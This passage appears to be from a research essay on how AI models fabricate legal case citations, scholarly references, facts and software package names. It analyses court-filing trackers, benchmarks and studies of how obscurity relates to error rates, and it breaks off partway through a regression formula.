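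The list had 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. It had 2,184 on 12 October, when Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it. It grew by about five entries a day both before and after May. Demir reports 2,203 entries for what is probably the same list, including 1,264 from 2026.

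Liu and colleagues' compilation of more than 1,000 filings combines their own finds with Charlotin's data, so it is not an independent count. The warnings that legal publishers put on decisions discussing false citations provide a better comparison. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026, Lexis had marked 889 American decisions and Westlaw 797, while Charlotin had listed 1,058. Federal courts issued about 68% of the decisions on Charlotin's list, 76% of those on Lexis's and 81% of those on Westlaw's. The vast majority of American cases are filed in state courts, so these shares probably reflect how much easier it is to find federal decisions.

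Matthew Lee, an English barrister, tracks AI hallucinations and fake citations in UK cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries as of 28 October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026). Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%. People or companies without a lawyer account for 64%, and lawyers for 18%. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

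These lists record the courts that received the filings. Testing whether models invent more obscure cases requires knowing which court supposedly decided each invented case. If someone cited a false Supreme Court decision to an employment tribunal, it would appear under employment tribunals in Lee's statistics.

### Which courts the invented cases claim

Some judges name the invented cases in their orders. One of the fullest accounts is in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), a disability benefits case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona. The claimant's lawyer filed a brief with 19 citations to 15 different cases. Judge Alison Bachus checked each citation and found that five to seven were sound. Cronkite News (2025) reported the other 12 as "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Only three of these are fabrications, while the rest misstate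 real cases.

This table lists the three, along with inventions from two other filings.

| Filing | Invented case | Court and year it claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Mavy*, Arizona | *Brown v. Colvin* | District of Arizona, 2016 |
| *Mavy*, Arizona | *Wofford v. Berryhill* | District of Arizona, 2018 |
| *Mavy*, Arizona | *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security* | District of Arizona, 2021 |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming | *Woods v. BNSF Railway* | District of Wyoming, 2016 |
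| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming | *Fitzgerald v. City of New York* | Southern District of New York, 2018 |
| Immigration case, Michigan | *Taylor v. Hott* | Sixth Circuit, 2018 |

In *Mavy*, the brief cites 15 cases. All three district court cases are invented, and all 12 appeals court cases are real. If court level made no difference, the chance that the three invented cases would be exactly the three from district courts is 1 in 455. But this is a single brief, and its writer may have asked a chatbot separately for local cases. The brief claimed that the District of Arizona had repeatedly recognised a certain rule, so the writer needed decisions from that court. The inventions may therefore reflect the need for local cases more than the obscurity of those cases.

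The invented details are plausible where they follow a rule. Carolyn Colvin and Nancy Berryhill each ran the Social Security Administration at the time of the supposed decision against her. The docket numbers start with a year shortly before each decision and end with the initials of real Arizona judges. But neither these numbers nor the Westlaw numbers led to the cases, according to an earlier order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona. The judge found cases with the same names from other courts.

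Prominence doesn't explain all the misstatements in the brief. The brief cites *Revels v. Berryhill*, a 2017 Ninth Circuit decision, three times, once with an accurate quotation and twice with quotations that do not appear in the opinion. A prediction based on how often courts cite *Revels* would assign all three citations the same risk.

*Wadsworth* has a similar pattern. The judge's order, which Lat quotes in *Morgan and Morgan Order to Show Cause for ChatGPT Fail*, lists nine cases, of which only one, a 2008 Tenth Circuit decision, is real. The judge searched the court's own filing system for the supposed Wyoming decisions and could not find them.

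Invented cases can also be attributed to higher courts. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that government lawyers cited *Taylor v. Hott*, an invented case that supposedly appeared in the *Federal Appendix*, a reporter for unpublished decisions. Of the six invented cases in *Mata*, two were attributed to federal courts of appeals and three to state appeals courts. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* notes that the lawyers in *Mata* had trouble finding federal precedents with their limited research subscription.

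Apparently nobody has recorded the court and year given in a large set of invented citations. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) sorts incidents by month and type, and finds that fabricated citations are the most common. Stanford CIS sorts 114 American cases involving lawyers by firm size, the side the firm represented and the tool used. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* examines individual citations. The company's checking program reviewed 2,073 of them, from federal filings that judges had criticised, and rated 8.4% as severe errors, such as a non-existent case or a mischaracterised holding. Filevine sells the program, so this figure needs independent confirmation.

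A study of the courts to which filings attribute invented decisions would also have to record the genuine citations in each filing. Finding that most invented citations are to district court decisions would matter only if such decisions made up a smaller share of the genuine citations.

### Why filings do not give an error rate

The number of entries in a list depends on several things that nobody has measured:

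entries = *N* × *f* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *f* is the share with a false citation, and *d* is the chance that a filing with a false citation leads to an entry. An entry requires someone to notice the error, a court to write about it, and the list's keeper to find the decision. Two thousand entries could come from 20,000 filings, if 20% had false citations and half of those led to an entry, or from two million filings, if 1% had false citations and a tenth of those led to an entry.

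The lists therefore can't show whether models are improving. According to Vaquill AI, entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. More use of AI, more careful judges or a higher error rate could each explain the rise.

Whether anyone notices an error is partly luck. In *Mavy*, the government's lawyers replied to the brief without mentioning any of the false citations, and the judge found them. Uneven detection could distort how false citations appear to be distributed across courts. Suppose models invented as many Supreme Court cases as district court cases, but judges noticed 90% of the false Supreme Court cases and only 45% of the false district court cases. A list of the cases they noticed would then contain twice as many false Supreme Court cases as false district court cases. The distortion could also go the other way, because a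 trial judge can easily check whether their own court issued a decision, as the judge in *Wadsworth* did.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. Most of them can't afford Westlaw or Lexis, so they are less able to check what a chatbot tells them. A court with many such litigants will have many entries even if models are accurate about its law.

Some false citations may not come from AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief, but the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part. The court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that one tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations without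 expressly finding that AI had produced them, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a Puerto Rico case from 2009.

### Research tools with retrieval

A research tool with retrieval finds documents and adds passages from them to the model's prompt. This should make fabrication depend less on how obscure a case is, because the model can copy a reporter citation instead of recalling it. But the search may return the wrong document, and the model may misread the right one or add something from memory.

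In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, with about 200 questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. UNC Law Library reports the tools' hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. For comparison, GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

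These rates combine misstatement with fabrication, so they don't mean that up to a third of the answers contained invented cases. In one response, Lexis+ AI applied the test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, and its prominence may have contributed to the error, because legal databases contain thirty years of opinions that apply its test.

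The vendors disputed the results. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true if every link led to a real document, even if the answer misread that document. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested its Practical Law tool instead of the Westlaw tool it designed for case research. The researchers then tested the Westlaw tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the vendors' tools. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Both results could be right, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions that customers may seldom ask, such as ones with false premises. The study tested products from 2024, which the vendors have since updated or replaced.

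Newer tests also find many errors in answers that rely on search. In Fan and colleagues' test, about 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims, on law and other subjects, failed even with web search. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which models wrote briefs, in part by searching CourtListener. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. These errors involved real cases, so checking that a case exists would not have caught them.

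Invented cases still appear in filings by lawyers who name a research tool. In April 2026, Charlotin recorded three invented cases in a filing linked to LexisNexis's Protégé and one in a filing linked to Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 117 name a tool. Thirty to forty of these name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. Nobody knows how many lawyers use each product without trouble, so we cannot tell from these numbers which is safer. A lawyer may also have used several tools and blamed the most respectable one.

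Ordinary web searches can also lead lawyers to cite invented cases. According to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search.

No published test appears to break down retrieval tools' errors by how often courts cite the case. The Vals AI test doesn't show whether jurisdiction affects errors, because its fifty-state surveys were also harder. If retrieval tools still make more errors on obscure cases, gaps in database coverage are a likely reason. When a database lacks a decision, a search for it may return nothing or a better-known case on a similar point. The model may then abstain, cite the better-known case for a rule it does not contain, or supply a citation from memory.

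When a tool retrieves cases from a database, the risk should depend more on whether the database has the case than on how often the case was repeated in the training text. An uncited decision in the database would be fairly safe, while a moderately cited one missing from it could be risky. Few researchers could detect this pattern, because most tests of legal AI cover federal courts, whose records are in a single system. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, runs CourtListener and plans to add filings from courts in five states.

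Legal databases can also contain fake cases. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, and both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days and now put warnings on such rulings. Without that correction, a research tool asked about the Montreal Convention's time limit could have retrieved *Varghese* and cited it.

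### Checking citations with an incomplete database

Models with retrieval can also check citations that someone else wrote. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs that lawyers filed before chatbots were available. They planted errors in half the excerpts and added the 300 model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study. Five models searched CourtListener and the web, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt, and listed the errors they found.

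GPT-5 did best. With search, it found 82.8% of the errors (recall), compared with 63.1% without search. Of the errors it flagged with search, 47.6% were correct (precision), giving an F1 score of 60.5%. This table shows results by error type for GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, both with search.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 97% |
| Mismatched names found | 97% | 94% |
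| Wrong page numbers found | 18% | 26% |
| Altered quotations found | 83% | 33% |
| Misrepresented holdings found | 84% | 50% |
| Real cases missing from CourtListener but flagged as false | 24% | 66% |

The overall recall of 82.8% may be slightly too high, because the rates by type imply about 77%. The scoring rule could explain the difference. It counts each flagged passage that overlaps with an error, so two flags on the same error count twice.

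GPT-5's precision would be lower on ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. If only one in twenty did, and GPT-5 missed errors and flagged accurate citations at the same rates, roughly one flag in eight would be correct.

Limited access to sources explains much of the difficulty. The page numbers missing from free databases account for the low scores on wrong pages. The test also includes 129 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match, mostly to decisions with only a Westlaw or Lexis number. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 31 of these and Qwen3.5 flagged 85. GPT-5 did better because it looked elsewhere. For one Westlaw number, it found a document on a University of Michigan website that gave the same number and the names of the parties. (The paper's appendix counts 41 citations that GPT-5 confirmed in such ways, while the main text counts 24.)

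Obscurity can therefore cause a checking tool to reject real cases, as well as a drafting tool to invent false ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are to non-existent cases, and CourtListener lacks 10% of the real ones, about the share in the original briefs. Searches would then fail for all 50 invented cases and 95 real ones, so only about a third of failed searches would be for invented cases. A failed search would be nearly conclusive evidence of invention for a famous case, which a free database almost certainly has, but much weaker evidence for an unpublished district court decision.

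Liu and colleagues created the benchmark's non-existent citations by changing the volume, reporter or page to something implausible, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". They altered only citations that CourtListener had. The benchmark therefore does not test the hardest situation, an invented case like *Hobbs* with a plausible Westlaw number and a real court's docket format. GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases may not apply to such inventions.

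Failed searches also use up a model's limited steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 36.7% of the excerpts, and running out of steps caused a quarter of the missed errors the researchers examined. It often repeated a search that had already found nothing. A single obscure citation can therefore keep the model from checking others in the same excerpt, including famous ones. Full briefs would be harder, since the longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

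A checking tool that uses only free sources should wrongly flag fewer real cases as invented in countries with better free databases. CanLII, a free Canadian service, has nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal described verifying a case as "a simple search on CanLII". With the same model, the tool should make fewer of these errors on Canadian cases than on American ones.

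### Predicting a court's citations from popularity

A research tool also has to choose which real authorities to cite, and citation counts provide some guidance. In *ICJ-Graph*, Wannasiwaporn, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured how much these counts help. They linked documents from the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between countries, to the cases, legal provisions and UN resolutions that those documents cite. They then gave five models basic facts about each of 199 decisions and asked them to predict what the Court had cited. The models answered either from memory or with search tools limited to documents that predated the decision.

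The researchers compared these predictions with lists of the most-cited authorities, which were the same for every decision. The longer list has 18 cases, 12 provisions and two resolutions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| | Cases | Provisions | UN resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited authorities, shorter list | 13.8 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Most-cited authorities, longer list | 17.9 | 23.2 | 2.4 |
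| GPT-5 mini, from memory | 14.6 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, with search | 22.2 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from memory | 27.7 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with search | 38.8 | 32.4 | 34.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, from memory | 37.2 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, with search | 41.5 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

Naming the same 18 famous cases every time scored 17.9, less than half of the best model's 41.5 but more than GPT-5 mini scored from memory. The lists might score higher if they accounted for dates. The researchers describe them as global, so they probably include cases too recent for the Court's early decisions to cite.

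Popularity was almost useless for predicting UN resolutions, presumably because each dispute involves different ones. Search helped most with resolutions, raising their score by more points than the score for cases in four of the five models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, gained 18 points for resolutions and 11 for cases. This pattern is consistent with search mainly helping with authorities that a model has rarely encountered, but *ICJ-Graph* does not report results by citation count. The comparison is also imperfect because only the models with search were restricted to authorities that their searches supported.

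## Scholarly references, encyclopedic facts and software packages

As with legal cases, a few scientific papers, rivers and software packages are well known and most are obscure. Researchers have tested whether models make more errors about the obscure ones. Scholarly references are the closest parallel to legal citations, because papers cite one another and each reference combines names with arbitrary numbers.

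### Citation counts and the accuracy of references

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 belonged to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. For the real papers, Niimi measured fidelity by cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as the generated and actual references become more alike. Fidelity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, rising by about 0.06 with each doubling of citations.

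That correlation excludes the 17 invented papers, which have no citation count. It therefore shows how prominence affects the details of a real reference, but not whether it affects the chance that a model invents one. (It also uses only 81 of the 83 real papers, perhaps because two had no citations and zero has no logarithm.)

Niimi's other comparison includes the invented papers, but in a way that exaggerates the effect. Niimi gives each reference 0, 1 or 2 points and splits all 100 at the median of 818 citations. The upper half averages 1.245 points and the lower half 0.725. The invented papers must have gone into the lower half, presumably with a count of zero. The averages then imply that the lower half had 17 invented papers, 31 partly wrong references and three correct ones, while the upper half had 37 partly wrong and 12 correct. Without the invented papers, the gap shrinks from 0.52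 points to 0.16. Among real papers, 24% of the references in the upper half were entirely correct, compared with 9% in the lower half, but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance.

Niimi also reports two change points, near 90 and 1,200 citations. The first comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to fidelity, rescaled to run from 0 for the worst record to 1 for the best. For a paper with *c* citations,

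rescaled fidelity = 1/(1 + *e*^(2.360 − 0.523 ln *c*))

The curve equals one half when ln *c* = 2.360/0.523 = 4.51, or about 90 citations. Every curve of this kind has a midpoint, so having one is not evidence of a sudden change. This curve rises slowly, reaching only 0.80 at 1,248 citations. The second change point is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of nearly perfect records. Niimi says that papers above that level are reproduced almost word for word, yet the published examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The data are compatible with a smooth relationship, as with the bend in the Supreme Court's prominence curve.

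### Which details models learn first

Among the partly wrong references, citation counts were more strongly correlated with the accuracy of titles and first authors than with that of other details. The correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.60 for titles, 0.50 for first authors, 0.37 for journals, 0.31 for pages and 0.25 for volumes. GPT-4.1 rarely got the co-authors or journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many places, but give volumes and pages only in reference lists.

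Court opinions repeat those numbers with nearly every citation, so citation counts may predict a model's recall of them better in law than in science.

The year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model bases the year on when a topic was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since its instructions were to give recent papers and its template contained the year 2023. All four published error examples have 2023 as the year, though the papers are from 2020 to 2022.

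Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a different order. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. When a model gave a real title with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the list of authors only 52%. Typically the first author was correct and the rest invented. Requiring a working identifier favours papers the model had learned well. For real titles without a working identifier, the journal and year were each right about two-thirds of the time, still far better than Niimi's results suggest. The order in which models learn these details probably varies with the subject, and the prompt can hide that order.

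Frequent citation also doesn't protect a paper from confusion with a similar one. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published two papers with nearly the same title on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images. GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a nonexistent third, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with mostly the same authors. The closest real paper had 19,612 citations. One would expect this kind of error if, as Hu and colleagues suggest, a common association can override the right one.

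Niimi tested one model in one field, and the model chose the papers. Half the references were to papers with 818 or more citations, so the sample provides little evidence about rarely cited papers.

### Audits across fields and models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The share counted as hallucinated was 27% in artificial intelligence, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate and environmental science, and 50% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to the availability of training text, since AI researchers post much of their work online while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

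All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works (74%) than for "seminal and foundational" ones (55%). Older landmarks have had more time to accumulate mentions. Both rates exceed the overall 42%, so they presumably come from only some of the prompts, and the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

Naser's rates overstate how often models invent references. The main analysis required a close match, and 58% of the references that failed were probably real papers with imperfect details. Accepting looser matches lowers the range of rates across models from 11–57% to 9–24%. The differences between fields could therefore come partly from imperfect details in references to real papers.

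An earlier, narrower study compared topics within one field, using one model. Naser reports that Linardon and colleagues found GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression and 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Measuring the prominence of the topic avoids the need for citation counts, which invented papers lack. A researcher could do the same for legal problems.

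The real papers that models cited in Naser's audit had median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. The median was 1,036 for GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest hallucination rate, and 362 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in legal drafting, so there is evidently no consistent relationship between a model's hallucination rate and how often the works it cites have been cited.

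Open-access papers made up 77 to 92% of the real references, compared with 50 to 55% of the literature. This may be only because highly cited papers are more often free to read. But if availability itself matters, citation counts will overstate how well models recall paywalled papers, and they may do the same for decisions available only on Westlaw.

Naser also found that agreement between models is a useful check. Of the titles given by only one model, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those given by at least three. Prominence may again explain part of this difference, because several models are more likely to name the same paper if it is famous. A real but obscure paper could therefore fail the check.

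The newest audit, by Topaz and colleagues, shows how much abstention affects fabrication rates. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, its rate was 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a rate of 13%. The audit didn't measure the popularity of papers, so it can't show whether Opus 4.8 declined mainly when the relevant papers were obscure. Fifty of the 69 test passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, and some of those may have no suitable real one.

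The models almost never reproduced those published fabrications. Most of these probably appeared in print only once or twice, so the result doesn't show whether models would learn a much-repeated fake such as *Varghese*.

Studies of published papers can also report an error rate, because the total number of papers checked is known. Lists of court filings don't provide that denominator. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found at least one invalid citation in 604 of 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security. The rate rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these errors are human, since the earliest papers predate chatbots. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) verified three hallucinated references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. An equivalent study in law would check a random sample of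 all briefs, including those that no judge had criticised.

### Asking about papers chosen in advance

In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked the reverse question, whether a model's memory of a paper could measure the paper's impact. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The papers' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with their citation counts.

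Several differences could explain why this is so much weaker than Niimi's 0.75. The median paper had 24 citations, so most of the sample was too obscure for the models to have learned much about it. Models can also guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and many of the models were small, with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The example of a title question includes the title, so a model could answer it from the question alone.

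The correlation was higher for papers from 2024 (0.19) than from 2023 (0.06), although the newer papers had hardly any citations when the models' training ended. Shen and colleagues infer that the models had picked up early signs of attention, such as online discussion. With only 134 papers from 2024, the difference between the years could be due to chance. If the inference is right, later citations and a model's memory can both reflect early attention, so a correlation between them does not prove that the model learned from repeated citations.

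### Popular and obscure subjects

Research on general facts established the link between frequency and accuracy before anyone tested it on case law. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that models answered a question more accurately when their training text contained more documents relevant to it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) found a similar link with Wikipedia page views in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Kandpal and colleagues' method is more direct because it counts documents in the training text itself, whereas a legal citation count is only a proxy for how often a case appears there.

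Newer tests complicate the pattern, because a model can also leave out facts it doesn't know. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject. Here precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources supported, and recall is the share of reference facts that the model covered. The reference facts came from Wikipedia and other web pages. The researchers measured popularity by counting each subject's entries in Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. Obscure subjects had fewer than 20 entries and popular ones had at least 50.

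| Model | Precision: obscure | Precision: middle | Precision: popular | Recall: obscure | Recall: middle | Recall: popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Only a slightly larger share of GPT-5.4's claims were unsupported when the subject was obscure than when it was popular, but the model left out much more about obscure subjects. Someone who checked only what it wrote could therefore conclude that popularity made no difference.

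DeepSeek V3.2 covered less of the obscure subjects too, but its precision was also 12 points lower for them than for popular ones, meaning a larger share of its claims about them was unsupported. Llama 4 Scout covered so little of any subject that obscurity could hardly lower its recall further.

The prompt probably caused part of the recall gap. In it, models read that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10, so a model could write less about an obscure subject just by following the instruction. Unsupported statements also aren't necessarily false. In the main test, on random subjects, the sources contradicted about 7% of GPT-5.4's statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 9%.

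The balance between omission and error can also shift within one model. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, the average number of facts per subject rose from 11 to 23 and recall rose from 17% to 31%, but precision fell from 85% to 77%. If these averages apply across subjects, only about 69% of the 12 additional statements were supported. At low effort, the model had apparently left out many facts it could recall and some it would have got wrong.

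### Tests with less omission

Omission was much less common when models wrote ordinary descriptions. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small open models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars. They ranked these items by page views and checked each claim against Wikipedia. GPT-5's precision was 0.74 to 0.88 for the most popular group, depending on the category, and 0.50 to 0.63 for the rarest. Yet its descriptions of rare rivers averaged 27 facts, compared with 30 for famous ones, and the averages for rare and famous disasters and cars were almost equal.

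Some of this gap may come from the checking method, since obscure subjects have shorter Wikipedia pages to check against. When the checker could also use Wikipedia search results, the gap narrowed from 14–25 points to 8–14, mainly because the scores of popular subjects fell. A separate check of river lengths is less affected by this problem. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the rarest, even though popular rivers are generally longer. GPT-5 also seems to have left out some low-confidence lengths, since the researchers could compare 420 of its lengths for rare rivers with Wikidata, but 507 from the small Qwen model.

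The two studies used different models, subjects and measures of popularity, so no single difference explains their results. The form of the request is a likely factor, because a list of facts can be short or empty, while a description usually has to fill a few paragraphs.

Other tests confirm that models differ in how readily they abstain. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of subjects correctly. Gemma hallucinated on 59% of subjects and Llama on 30%, because Llama abstained far more often.

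Abstention can also depend on familiarity. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B consistently refused to describe 28 of 42 obscure real athletes, 24 of 42 invented ones and only seven of 42 well-known ones. If models behave similarly with case law, a refusal would suggest that a case is unfamiliar to the model, but would be poor evidence that it is fake.

Giordano and Razniewski also included 100 subjects that do not exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek wrote the most, with an average of 45 statements about each subject for which it invented facts. A model can therefore be careful about obscure real subjects and still invent facts when a question wrongly assumes that something exists, as GPT-4 did when asked about imaginary dissents.

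In legal research, citation checks cannot detect relevant cases that a model has left out. A model that omits cases it can't recall might write a brief with only accurate citations but miss the obscure decision that controls the outcome. Lists of false citations in court filings would not include that error.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by name from public registries. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malware. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models invented package names in almost 200,000 responses to programming prompts. The rates ranged from 3.6% of the packages mentioned for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini.

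Package names are in some respects easier to get right than references, because they are short, often describe what the package does, and include no page number. A rate per mention also gives the most weight to the packages that models recommend most often, so it could be low even if models often got obscure packages wrong. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of Churilov's five models on packages but the highest of Naser's ten on references, so a model's record with one kind of name evidently doesn't predict its record with another.

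Churilov does not compare popular packages with obscure ones, so the link to popularity remains untested. The closest evidence is a comparison by age, between prompts labelled LY and AT, which apparently stand for "last year" and "all time". All five models invented more packages on the LY prompts. The pooled rates were 3.1% for LY and 2.3% for AT on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 5.4% for LY and 4.8% for AT on questions written by a language model. Newer packages have had less time to appear in training text, but they may also be less familiar for other reasons.

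Confusion with real package names also appears to contribute to invented ones. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Those registered packages may be obscure, so this doesn't show that such errors are more common with popular packages. The registries contain about five million names, so some near matches are also likely by chance.

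Repetition in the training data may explain other errors that the models share. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its parts. Models trained on those tutorials would learn the wrong name from many sources. For example, all five models treated parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework, as separate packages.

### Law as a test bed for the long tail

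Badhe and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Some count mentions in training text, while others use page views or database entries, and these measures can give different results. For natural disasters, Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between English and Chinese page views. They warn that such measures are not interchangeable.

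Legal citation counts are more clearly connected to a model's training text than page views are, because reading a page adds nothing to that text. Scholarly citation counts share this advantage, but many papers are behind paywalls, whereas free archives of court opinions would let a researcher count how often each case appears in the text itself.

Another test would use the dates of citing opinions to find decisions that courts rarely cited before a model's training ended but have cited often since. If accuracy depends on repetition in opinions, the model should do no better on these decisions than on ones that remained obscure. If it does better, early commentary or some feature of the cases themselves may explain part of the usual link between citations and accuracy. This test would distinguish between the two possibilities that Shen and colleagues' results leave open.

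Law also ranks courts before anyone cites their decisions, so a researcher can separate a court's rank from how often its decisions are cited. Scientific journals differ in prestige, but no rule requires later authors to follow particular papers.

Two features of law limit how far its results apply to other long-tail knowledge. First, a huge citation count may only mean that a case settles a routine procedural point, as *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* does. Second, case names carry less information than paper titles. The title of a paper on image recognition usually contains words from its topic, but nothing in the name *Farmer v. Brennan* suggests prison safety. A model therefore cannot reconstruct a case name from its subject, and it needs only two surnames to invent a plausible one.

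Checking whether a legal case exists is harder than checking whether a software package does, because no database of American case law is complete enough to give a definite answer. A package registry can give one, although the answer may change. Twenty-five of the 2,282 package names that Churilov's models invented became real packages within about six months.

The results in law probably carry over best to other arbitrary identifiers. PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, assigns each paper a number that serves much the same purpose as a reporter citation. When Topaz and colleagues' models named a real paper, 28% of the references lacked a working identifier. One reference gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics, the same kind of error as giving a real case name with another case's Westlaw number.

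## How well citation structure can predict errors

A case's place in the citation network would be more useful to a lawyer if it gave a probability of error before anyone checked the model's answer. No published method seems to do this for legal errors. Dahl and colleagues come closest, but they only show how error rates vary with one characteristic at a time and don't test whether the patterns hold for cases outside their sample.

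Such a model needs a citation network as well as Dahl and colleagues' data. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026), a study of how judges reach higher courts, assembled 740,887 federal cases and 5,183,294 citations between them, and calculated each case's PageRank.

### A regression for errors about known cases

Logistic regression suits a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is wrong. If *p* is the probability of an error, the odds of an error are *p*/(1 − *p*). The regression treats the logarithm of these odds as a sum:

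ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log₁₀ *k* + *b*₂*a* + *b*₃*a*² + *C* + *J* + *T*

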